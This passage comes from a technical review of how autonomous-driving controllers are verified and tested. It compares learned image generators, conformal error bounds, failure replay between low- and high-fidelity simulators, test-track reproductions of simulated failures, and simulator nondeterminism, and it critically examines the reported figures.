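Akinwande and colleagues address this problem by training an image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting conditions, so a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. They tested it on a car that brakes for an obstacle, using images from the driving simulator CARLA. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, their generator scored 0.71 for greyscale images and 0.82 for colour ones. The older generators for the same task scored 0.45 and 0.49.

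Their verification results depend on which generator they used.

| | Older greyscale generator | New colour generator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cells proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a confirmed failure | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells without a result | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time on a GPU | 1,043 hours | 550 hours |

The only complete result uses the older generator, which reproduces the scene poorly. The colour result is incomplete, mainly because the team hadn't yet analysed most of the remaining cells. The colour result also uses a different network to estimate distance from the image. The original network, at full size, is more than twice as accurate but much harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

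### Bounding the error of the generator

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, include the generator's error in the verification. Their generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image per state. Training penalises it for wrong pixels and for images that make the controller issue a different command. They run the system twice from each of many random starts, once with the camera and once with the generator, and record the largest distance between the two paths. They use conformal inference, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their surrogate, to turn these distances into a limit with a failure probability of at most 5%, and enlarge the reachable set by that limit.

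They tested the method on three standard control problems, in which the system must be in a target region after 20 steps. The last two rows give the share of successful starting cells that the method confirmed as successful. The paper defines this share inconsistently, but only this reading explains why the share falls when the reachable sets grow.

| | Pole balanced on a cart | Car on a hill | Pendulum |
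|---|---|---|---|
| 95% limit on the distance between paths | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Same limit for an older generator with latent variables | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| Cells confirmed without the limit | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Cells confirmed with the limit | 13% | 94% | 65% |

A small error can have a large effect on the results for the pole. The pole's angle must end within 12° (0.209 rad) of vertical. Subtracting 0.093 rad from each side means the reachable set must fit within 6.7° of vertical, and most cells fail this stricter test. Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to the pole's instability, which amplifies small errors.

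The 5% applies to starts drawn at random from the whole starting set, not to each cell. The pole problem has 3,600 cells, so all the runs that exceed the limit could come from the same 180 cells. A cell that the method confirms could therefore fail every time. The "camera" in these tests is the program that draws the benchmark's pictures, so the limit describes the gap between two pieces of software.

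One way to tighten the error bound is to let it depend on the state, as in the simulation gap function described earlier. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this idea to the error of a network that estimates the state from measurements. For a car on a hill, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only with time. A later article, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), uses a genetic algorithm to divide the states into regions that make the bounds as tight as possible.

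Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle with an error of up to 2 m at long range and 0.2 m at close range. With a single bound of 2 m, M would include a large error just before the car stops, where it is most harmful. Separate bounds would limit the large error to the first part of the approach, but each region needs its own data. If a run passes through five regions and the total failure probability may be at most 5%, each region could have a bound that fails in at most 1% of runs. Setting such a bound takes at least 99 recorded runs per region.

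*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) avoids a learned generator. It breaks the scene into objects, such as a cart and a pole, and calculates how each one moves and turns in the image as the state changes. It then layers the objects and derives upper and lower bounds for every pixel. These bounds are guaranteed to contain every image that the assumed scene can produce, so no sampling error remains. The method suits the simple drawings of control benchmarks, but applying it to a real street would first require listing every object and describing how its appearance changes with the light.

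## What does replaying a failure in another simulator show?

Even when engineers have no bound on the mismatch between two models, they can replay a failure from one model in the other. If the failure recurs, it occurs in both models. If it disappears, engineers can conclude much less, because the replay tests only one run and a slightly different one may still fail. Engineers usually replay failures from a fast, simplified simulator in a slower, more detailed one. The verified model M can also serve as the fast simulator.

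### Three outcomes of a replay

In a made-up example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards a crossing 40 m away, and a pedestrian is in its path from 3.1 to 4.1 s. In the simpler simulator, the car doesn't react, reaches the crossing at 4.0 s and hits the pedestrian. An engineer then replays the pedestrian's movements in a high-fidelity simulator.

| In the richer simulator | Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|---|
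| the car arrives at 4.05 s and hits the pedestrian | the failure recurs | both simulators contain this failure |
| the car arrives at 4.2 s and hits the pedestrian only if the pedestrian starts 0.2 s later | the failure recurs after a small change | the richer simulator contains a similar failure |
| the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 2.5 s onwards and stops 5 m short | the failure disappears | this run is safe in the richer simulator, but others may not be |

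In the second case, the crash comes from a different run, so the engineer has to recompute its probability. The engineer also has to limit the size of the change, because a tester free to change the run in any way can almost always force a crash.

In the third case, the failure in the simpler simulator may be spurious, but that doesn't mean the controller is safe in the higher-fidelity one. A pedestrian who steps out when the car is 5 m away would still get hit there.

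### Why exact replay is fragile

An engineer can copy a run's disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise, into a second simulator, but that simulator computes its own states from them. Several differences between the simulators can then change the outcome.

If the low-fidelity simulator works in steps of 0.5 s and the high-fidelity one in steps of 0.1 s, the engineer has to repeat each recorded movement five times. This also changes the failure's likelihood. If the high-fidelity simulator draws each movement independently from the same distribution, a movement with probability 0.1 becomes five movements with a joint probability of 0.00001.

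The richer simulator may also have variables that the recording lacks. For example, a recording from a simulator that gives the car a noisy position contains no noise values for individual laser beams, so the engineer has to make them up or set them to zero.

Feedback can enlarge any such difference, as it can with component swaps. For example, a car that brakes slightly sooner may no longer hit a pedestrian who follows the recorded movements.

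The outcome can change even if only the simulator does. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports an example in which one lane-keeping model drove the same 70 m road with three curves in three simulators. The model failed in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity.

### Replay in both directions

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) replayed failures between two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. PeVi, the system under test, warns drivers about pedestrians. The researchers made the scene, a straight road with one car and one pedestrian, as similar as possible in both simulators. A genetic search produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each. A scenario counted as a failure if PeVi didn't detect the pedestrian and the car came within 1 m or half a second of hitting them.

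| | From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Failures replayed | 229 | 236 |
| Failed again | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer dangerous | 106 | 24 |
| Other scenarios that became failures | 38 of 171 | 0 of 164 |

The two searches found almost the same number of failures, but most of the PreScan failures did not recur in Pro-SiVIC. The last row shows 38 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed the same pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. An engineer who replayed only the failing PreScan runs would miss these failures.

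PeVi only warns the driver and never brakes, so the discrepancies arose without its output affecting the car's path. A controller that steers or brakes could make them larger. Differences in the movement and sensor models probably caused most of the discrepancies. Message timing also differed, with PeVi missing about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so Borg and colleagues ran every scenario in Pro-SiVIC 20 times and used the most frequent result. The simulator versions date from 2018 and 2019, so the percentages may not hold for current versions.

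They also looked for conditions that explain the failures. The car's speed mattered most in PreScan, while the pedestrian's direction and speed mattered most in Pro-SiVIC. The only condition that held in both simulators was a car speed of at least 72 km/h, at which every generated scenario failed. A shared condition like this is more useful to an engineer than a single run that fails in both simulators.

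### The backward algorithm

Koren and colleagues use a failure found in the low-fidelity simulator as the starting point for a new search in the high-fidelity one. They adapted the backward algorithm, which other researchers had developed to teach a program to play a difficult video game from one recorded demonstration, and replaced the demonstration with the recorded failure.

1. Adaptive stress testing (AST) runs in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
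2. The engineer converts the recorded actions to the richer simulator's format, which gives a sequence of states to start from.
3. Training in the richer simulator begins ten steps before the end of this sequence. The adversary, a neural network, only has to learn how to cause a crash from there.
4. When a batch of runs contains a failure, the starting point moves back by four steps and training continues.
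5. If a set number of training rounds passes without a failure, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the candidate as spurious.
6. If training succeeds all the way back to the beginning, the result is a complete run that fails in the richer simulator.

The fifth step tolerates some failures early in training because the end of the low-fidelity run may not resemble any crash in the high-fidelity simulator, even though an earlier part of the run leads towards one. Training also varies the actions at random, so the final run can differ considerably from the recorded one.

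Working backwards saves computation because the adversary has already learned how to finish a run when it starts to learn an earlier part, and because the first training runs are only about ten steps long. The algorithm therefore rejects many spurious candidates before simulating a full run. A rejection means only that training found no failure near the candidate within its budget.

The tests use the crosswalk scenario described earlier. Each case imitates one way simulators can differ. In the first, the low-fidelity simulator takes steps of 0.5 s and the high-fidelity one takes steps of 0.1 s. In the second, the low-fidelity simulator rounds every state variable to one decimal place. In the third, it leaves out the tracker, a filter that smooths the car's noisy measurements of the pedestrian. In the fourth, the simulator with the tracker serves as the low-fidelity one, and the high-fidelity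 one adds laser beams and a map of occupied space.

| Difference | Steps in the cheap simulator | Rich steps, direct search | Rich steps, backward algorithm from scratch | Rich steps, cheap policy loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Rounding of states | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker switched off | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

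"From scratch" means that the adversary's network starts untrained in the richer simulator. In the last column, the network starts with what it learned in the simpler simulator. This wasn't possible in the perception case, because the adversary there also controls the noise of the laser beams, so it needs a network of a different shape.

The reduction in high-fidelity steps does not count the steps run in the low-fidelity simulator. With the tracker switched off, the from-scratch method saves 26,200 high-fidelity steps but runs 112,000 low-fidelity ones, so it saves time overall only if a high-fidelity step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a low-fidelity one. When the simulators differ in time step, the break-even ratio is about 1. The rounding and tracker cases only stand in for real differences in fidelity, and their two simulators probably ran at similar speeds, so the method may have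 taken longer in those cases than a direct search.

In all four cases, the backward algorithm also found a more probable failure than the direct search did. However, the paper gives one result per case and no spread over repeated runs, and reinforcement learning results often vary a lot between runs.

The last test used DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in the low-fidelity simulator, the backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps of DriveSim. Those DriveSim steps took ten hours, or about 9 s each. At that speed, 44,800 steps of direct search would take more than four days. Koren and colleagues did not run a direct search in DriveSim, so how much time the backward algorithm saved is unknown. The car's controller was still the simple rule-based driver model.

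Loading the policy trained in the low-fidelity simulator was faster than training from scratch whenever it worked, but in several cases outside the table it found no failure, while training from scratch did. The policy's actions may have become almost fixed during the low-fidelity training, so it explored too little in the new simulator. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the loaded policy first and training from scratch if it finds no failure.

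### One statistical model for several simulators

The backward algorithm finishes its search in the faster simulator before it uses the higher-fidelity one, whereas multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation switches between them throughout. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) introduced this method for falsification.

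Each test has a setting e, such as the starting position and the mass of a pole, and produces a robustness value ρ, which is negative if the run violates the requirement. The method links the two simulators with the equation

ρ_rich(e) = η · ρ_cheap(e) + g(e),

where η is a constant and g is the remaining gap, which may vary with the setting. The method describes both ρ_cheap and g as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for every untested setting and attaches an uncertainty, which is larger far from the tested settings.

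Suppose that η is 0.9 and that the gap near some setting, estimated from earlier tests in both simulators, is −0.10. A test there in the low-fidelity simulator passes with a robustness of 0.05. The predicted robustness in the high-fidelity simulator is 0.9 · 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.055, which is a failure. The method can therefore lead the search to a failure that doesn't occur in the low-fidelity simulator, but only if it has already run the high-fidelity simulator nearby.

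To choose the next test, the method estimates how much each possible test would reduce the uncertainty about where ρ_rich is lowest, divides this reduction by the resources the test needs, and picks the setting and simulator with the highest ratio. For example, if a test in the rich simulator would give 1.0 units of information and need 5 units of resources, and a test in the simpler simulator would give 0.3 and need 1, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.3, so the method runs the test in the simpler simulator next.

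The first experiments used three standard control problems: a pole balanced on a cart, a car on a hill and a lunar lander. The low-fidelity simulator was the same program with noisy or rounded states, and Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that a high-fidelity test took five times as much computation as a low-fidelity one. Using both simulators reduced the number of high-fidelity tests by about 10 to 24% compared with Bayesian optimisation in the high-fidelity simulator alone. If one low-fidelity test replaced each high-fidelity test saved, total computation fell by only 8 to 19%. For the lander, the search in the high-fidelity simulator alone also found a more severe violation on average, with a robustness of −0.55, against −0.36 and −0.49 for the searches that also used low-fidelity tests.

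Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, measured the ratios of computation between simulators and added a third simulator of intermediate fidelity. The savings below are in computation per confirmed failure, again compared with Bayesian optimisation in the highest-fidelity simulator alone.

| Problem | Cost ratio, richest to cheapest | Saving with two or three simulators |
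|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 20.8 | 32% and 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 65% and 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 18% and 26% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 3% and 58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 61% and 70% |

The paper is inconsistent, at least for the pole and merging problems, about which saving came from using two simulators and which from using three. Its explanation suggests that adding the third simulator reduced the saving in both problems, because tests that need more computation replaced tests that need less.

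These savings also reflect more than computing time. Shahrooei and colleagues calculate the cost ratio by multiplying the ratio of running times by a measure of how similar the simulators' runs are, so a fast simulator that behaves very differently counts as slower than it is. This makes sense for choosing tests, but it makes the savings hard to convert into hours.

Shahrooei and colleagues took the failures found in lower-fidelity simulators and replayed them in the highest-fidelity one to check whether they were real. When the search mixed simulators, the share of failures that proved real was about 26% higher for the pole, 30% higher for the lander and 12% higher for highway driving than when it used only the lower-fidelity simulators. But for the same number of tests, searching only the highest-fidelity simulator found more real failures in four of the five problems. Mixing simulators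 therefore helps when high-fidelity tests take a lot of computation.

"Fidelity" has a loose meaning in these experiments. The highest-fidelity merging simulator is the one with the most aggressive traffic, and the highest-fidelity pole simulator pushes the cart with twice the force of the lowest-fidelity one. The results show that the method can link simulators that behave differently, but not that any of them is realistic. Shahrooei and colleagues concede that the linear link may be too simple. Robustness can jump when a small change in the setting makes a car miss a pedestrian, and a smooth statistical model represents these jumps poorly.

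### Searching a learned model and confirming each failure

Engineers who don't have a simulator that needs little compute can learn one from runs of the system under test. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) describes a method for doing this.

1. Run the system once with a random input.
2. Train a neural network to predict how fast the state changes at each moment.
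3. Search for a short formula that reproduces the network's predictions. The formula is the surrogate.
4. Compute the input that makes the surrogate violate the requirement as badly as possible. A formula makes this easier than a network, because the solver can use exact derivatives.
5. Run the system with this input. If it fails, the failure is confirmed. If it doesn't, add the run to the training data and return to step 2.

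A spurious failure is useful here because it provides data from the region where the surrogate was wrong. The next surrogate should be more accurate there, so the same error is less likely to recur.

The test system was a simulated magnet that floats above a coil, with a neural network controlling the current. The requirements concerned how quickly the magnet settles at the position an operator sets. Kötz and colleagues ran the method ten times per requirement and allowed up to ten experiments per run.

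| Requirement | Searches that found a failure | Mean number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Settles within the standard tolerance | 10 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Settles within a wider tolerance | 10 of 10 | 2.4 |
| Passes through a given sequence of ranges in the first 3 s | 6 of 10 | 4.8 |

For the second requirement, the best competing tool, FReaK, needed about 31 experiments on average in one version of the benchmark and 534 in the other. For the third, FReaK found a failure in all ten searches but needed 165 to 192 experiments. The new method therefore uses far fewer experiments, but within its low limit it missed a failure in four of ten searches. The figures for other tools come from a 2024 competition, and Kötz and colleagues did not repeat those tests.

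The experiment counts leave out the computing time for training and for the formula search. They also exclude runs in which the solver stopped without a proper solution but the system failed anyway, though an engineer would count these because the failures are just as real. The magnet is a small system without abrupt switches, and the method doesn't yet handle systems that have them.

### Failures that only the richer simulator has

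Koren and colleagues hope that most failures in the high-fidelity simulator also exist in the low-fidelity one, but they acknowledge that some may have no close counterpart there. A search that starts from low-fidelity failures could miss these. They consider this acceptable for finding a likely and instructive failure, but not for estimating the total probability of failure, because the estimate could be far too low.

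This limitation is more serious when the engineer has proved M safe, because no disturbance within W then produces a failure to replay. The engineer could let the disturbances in M exceed W until it fails, then start the backward algorithm from that run. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation does not need this step, because it also learns from the margins of safe runs.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often low-fidelity and high-fidelity driving simulators agree. It tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX, in 592 scenarios. The low-fidelity simulators gave the software exact positions and used simple equations of motion. The two types of simulator agreed on the result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, almost always because both runs were safe. Both runs failed in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Of the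 scenarios with a failure in at least one simulator, at most about 7% had a failure in both.

SimFusion trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the low-fidelity simulator, and otherwise in the high-fidelity one. A genetic search then uses the results to create new scenarios. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the high-fidelity simulator confirmed, with the number of tests in brackets.

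| Scenario and time limit | Cheap only | Rich only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 h | 17 (663) | 76 (360) | 247 (410) |
| Another car cuts in, 2.5 h | 0 (613) | 129 (320) | 177 (305) |
| Highway lane change, 6 h | 6 (273) | 16 (70) | 44 (118) |

In the second row, the search in the low-fidelity simulator ran about 600 tests and found no failures that recurred in the high-fidelity simulator, while a search in the high-fidelity simulator found 129 failures. An engineer who replayed only the low-fidelity failures would have concluded that the car handles other cars cutting in.

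The classifier seems to contribute only modestly to SimFusion's advantage, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute the advantage to it. SimFusion did only 17% better with the classifier than with a random choice of simulator for Autoware Mini, and 22% better for FrenetiX. Based on the 22% difference, a random choice would have found about 36 failures in the highway scenario, still more than twice as many as the rich simulator alone. The time limits also exclude the time needed to confirm the failures afterwards.

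SimFusion still misses failures. When the team reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the lane-change tests failed in the high-fidelity one. The classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree on these scenarios.

Engineers can make the same check with any low-fidelity simulator by rerunning some of its safe runs in a high-fidelity one. If 59 safe runs drawn at random all stay safe there, the sampling bound described earlier gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of the low-fidelity simulator's safe runs would fail in the high-fidelity one.

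## Do failures found in simulation occur on real vehicles?

A high-fidelity simulator is still a model, so a failure found in it may not occur in a real car. Engineers can test whether it does by rebuilding the scene on a test track or by looking for the same situation in recordings of real traffic. Checking whether the failure occurs in other simulators takes less effort but provides only indirect evidence.

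### A test track and its digital copy

An early study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), compared the results of a search in a simulator with the behavior of a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The researchers scanned part of the site with lasers and cameras to build a three-dimensional copy for the LGSVL Simulator. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from Baidu, controlled both the simulated car and the real one.

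In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates and then walks on. Three numbers describe the pedestrian:

- the delay before the pedestrian starts walking (7 to 15 s),
- the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m),
- the length of the pause (1 to 3 s).

A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its side, so a run can count as unsafe even when a pedestrian beside the car is more than a metre away from it.

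Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 randomly drawn settings, and about 2% of the runs were unsafe. Most of the unsafe settings lay close together. Other unsafe settings, in which the pedestrian started late, were hard to reproduce with the track's equipment, so the team left them out. They chose seven tests: two that failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three safe ones with settings close to failures (M1 to M3), and two surrounded by other safe settings (S1 and S2).

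On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so an operator began a countdown when the car moved off and then started the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
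|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44 and 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 and 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48 and 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73 and 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85 and 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 and 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of the failing tests were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs that should have been safe were safe. In the other, a run of M3, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Repeats of the same test also differed widely; distances for M2 ranged from about 3 to 14 m. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated one did.

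### What the 23 runs support

If the runs were independent, five unsafe runs out of eight would give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91% for the true rate. For the runs that should have been safe, the interval would be 68% to 99.8%. But repeats of one test share the same settings, so the eight runs cover only two failing settings and give little information about the other two dozen or so. Both settings came from the main group of failures, where a small timing error is likely to produce another unsafe setting. An isolated failure would probably recur less often.

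The data suggest that simulation results are somewhat informative about track results. Of the seven tests, the two that failed in simulation also had the highest shares of unsafe track runs. If simulation and track results were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 21.

The 93.3% is harder to interpret because the team didn't choose the settings for the track runs at random. If the real car were safe in 95% of all settings, a simulator that predicted every test would be safe would be right 95% of the time. However, ten of the 15 runs used settings close to simulated failures, so the 14 safe runs are somewhat stronger evidence.

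A failure found in simulation can also recur on a real vehicle for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to find the probable cause of each unsafe run. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. Test F1 failed once because of perception and once because of planning. The team diagnosed only the track runs, so it is unclear whether the simulated failures had the same causes. If they did not, fixing the fault seen in simulation might not fix the one in the real car.

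### How far apart were the simulated and real paths?

Hand timing explains some of the differences. To remove its effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the actual timing from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which, like the (τ, ε)-closeness described earlier, combines differences in time and position. Two paths that differ by 1 m at a single point have a distance of 1, and so do two identical paths shifted by 1 s.

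The real and simulated paths were still 5.05 to 10.88 apart on average, depending on the run. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. A different computer and simulated laser scans with fewer points may also have contributed.

A known bound on this distance would make it possible to guarantee a safety requirement on the real car by meeting a stricter one in simulation. Suppose the bound were 5 m, slightly less than the smallest measured value, and the pedestrian moved identically in simulation and on the track. The simulated car would then have to stay 7.5 m from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 m on the track. None of the seven simulated tests meets this condition, because the car came within 5.95 m of the pedestrian in every one. Fremont and colleagues likewise conclude that their simulation is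 not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car. The differences between simulation and track build up over a whole run, unlike the one-step gaps that the study of two robots added to its model.

### Looking for the failure in recorded data

Rebuilding every simulated failure on a track would take too much work. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using existing recordings instead.

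1. The engineer describes the failing situation in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. A description might be "another car is 4 to 10 m ahead and not in an intersection".
2. An algorithm searches a collection of real sensor data for scenes that match. It reads only the labels, which give the position, heading and type of every object.
3. The engineer runs the perception software on the matching data and checks whether the failure persists.

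A scene matches if the Scenic program could have generated it. For example, the description above matches a car 7 m ahead but not one 12 m ahead. The algorithm translates the description into formulas and uses a solver to check whether the labelled values satisfy them. It ignores extra objects, so a pedestrian elsewhere in the scene doesn't prevent a match.

Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Three people searched the same images by hand, and the table counts only matches all three agreed on.

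| Situation | Found by all three people | Found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the car's path in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Car driving against traffic, with another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Vehicle cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on. Of the 16 additional images in the first row, eight were correct and eight came from wrong labels. For example, a pedestrian on the pavement was labelled as standing in an intersection.

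These experiments cover only the second step. Kim and colleagues did not check whether any simulated failure persisted on real images, so their results don't show how many simulated failures are genuine. The third step could also establish less about rare situations, because few real images match them. If the software passes on two independent matching images, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence), compared with about 6% if it passes on 50. If the search finds no matching images, the engineer at least learns which data to collect.

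Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, extended the search to video. A description can include behaviour, such as a car changing lanes to avoid a stationary one. They report that their algorithm was more accurate and orders of magnitude faster than the commercial AI models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, although the accuracy test used only five videos per scenario. These experiments also test the search rather than whether failures found in simulation persist on real vehicles.

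A recording doesn't change in response to the software under test. If the software brakes, the next recorded image still shows the view from a car that didn't. Recordings can therefore show whether the software detects a pedestrian or what it would do next, but not whether a collision would occur in closed loop. They are better suited to confirming a failure like the missed pedestrian on the track than one in which the car repeatedly starts and stops.

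### Agreement between simulators

A failure that occurs in several independently built simulators is less likely to be caused by an error in one of them. How often two simulators agree can depend on which one's scenarios are replayed in the other, as Borg and colleagues found for PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

How closely two simulators agree also depends on what the engineer measures. When 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios were replayed in PreScan, the pedestrian's closest distance to the warning area in front of the car changed by at most 1 m in 87% of cases, but the shortest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 s in 49%. One reason is that the warning system reports 4 s whenever its sensor doesn't detect the pedestrian, so a small difference in detection can produce a large difference in time.

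In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings, to predict failures in a third simulator, a digital copy of a one-sixteenth-scale physical car. Three neural networks kept the car in its lane. Each had one version trained on ordinary simulator images and another trained on images altered to look real.

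They grouped the test roads by number of bends and sharpness of the tightest bend. For each group, they multiplied the share of tests that failed in one simulator by the share that failed in the other. The table shows the correlation between each prediction and the failures in the digital copy, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both combined |
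|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, altered to look real | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, altered to look real | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, altered to look real | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination did best in four of the six cases, though in two of them by no more than 0.01. Its main advantage is that an engineer who doesn't know which simulator is better avoids relying on the worse one. This advantage was absent in the last row, where the combination did worse than either simulator alone.

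Multiplying the shares gives a predicted failure rate of zero to any group of roads on which the car always fails in one simulator and never in the other. This removes spurious failures, but also genuine ones that only one simulator reproduces, which is a drawback for safety testing. The product ranks groups but doesn't estimate how often the car will fail. If both simulators show failures on half the roads in a group, for example, the product is a quarter.

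The comparison also doesn't include the physical car. Biagiola and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering angles on the car and in its digital copy had statistically indistinguishable distributions. That supports using the copy as a reference but doesn't show that the car and the copy fail on the same roads.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents MultiSim, a method that searches for failures by running every road in two simulators and favouring roads on which both show similarly bad driving. A sample of the failures was then rerun, five times each, in simulators that the search hadn't used. A failure counted as valid only if it occurred every time.

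| Search method | Simulators used for the check | Valid failures, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | the other two | 47% |
| Digital siblings | the third | 65% |
| MultiSim | the third | 70% |

The comparison favours the methods that use two simulators, because their failures had already occurred in both and had to recur in only one more. Even so, about three in ten of MultiSim's failures didn't recur reliably in the third simulator.

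Simulators can also share errors, but a common game engine is evidently a poor predictor of how similarly two simulators behave. Udacity and the small car's simulator both run on Unity and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, whereas BeamNG models how they deform. Yet BeamNG predicted the small car's failures better than Udacity in five of the six cases in the table of correlations.

### Simulations that do not repeat

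Rerunning a simulated failure is a simple way to check it only if the simulator and the software under test behave the same way every time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in the driving simulator CARLA between tests with identical starting conditions. Collisions and heavy computer load increased the variation.

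The driving software can have the same effect. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many Apollo failures found in simulation were not completely reproducible, mainly because Apollo behaved differently from run to run. In the track study, the LGSVL Simulator was deterministic, yet five supposedly identical simulations differed by 1.11 to 3.67 on the Skorokhod metric. Fremont and colleagues attribute this to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

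*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes significant non-determinism in commonly used simulators, and lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

This variation can look like a mismatch between models. In a made-up example, a search runs 1,000 tests once each. Ten of them always fail, 200 fail one time in 20, and the rest never fail. The search will find about 20 failures, ten of each kind. If an engineer reruns those 20 tests in the same simulator, only about 10.5 will fail on average. Nearly half of the failures disappear even though the model has not changed. An engineer who instead replayed the tests in another simulator or on a track would wrongly attribute that loss to a difference between models.

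An engineer should therefore repeat a failing test in the original simulator before comparing it with anything else. A test that fails in 30% of runs needs nine repeats for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The track study lists only one simulated result for each of its seven tests. If F1 and F2 also fail in about 60% of repeated simulations, the five unsafe track runs out of eight closely match the simulator. If they fail in every simulation, the real car is probably safer than the simulated one in these settings.

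Some researchers instead discard tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. Discarding them makes a data set cleaner but may remove useful evidence, because a real car's software can also vary from run to run. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests with highly variable results may reveal an undesirable sensitivity in the driving software.

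One run per setting is not enough to choose a disturbance bound from the logs of such a simulator, because another run of the same setting may contain larger residuals.
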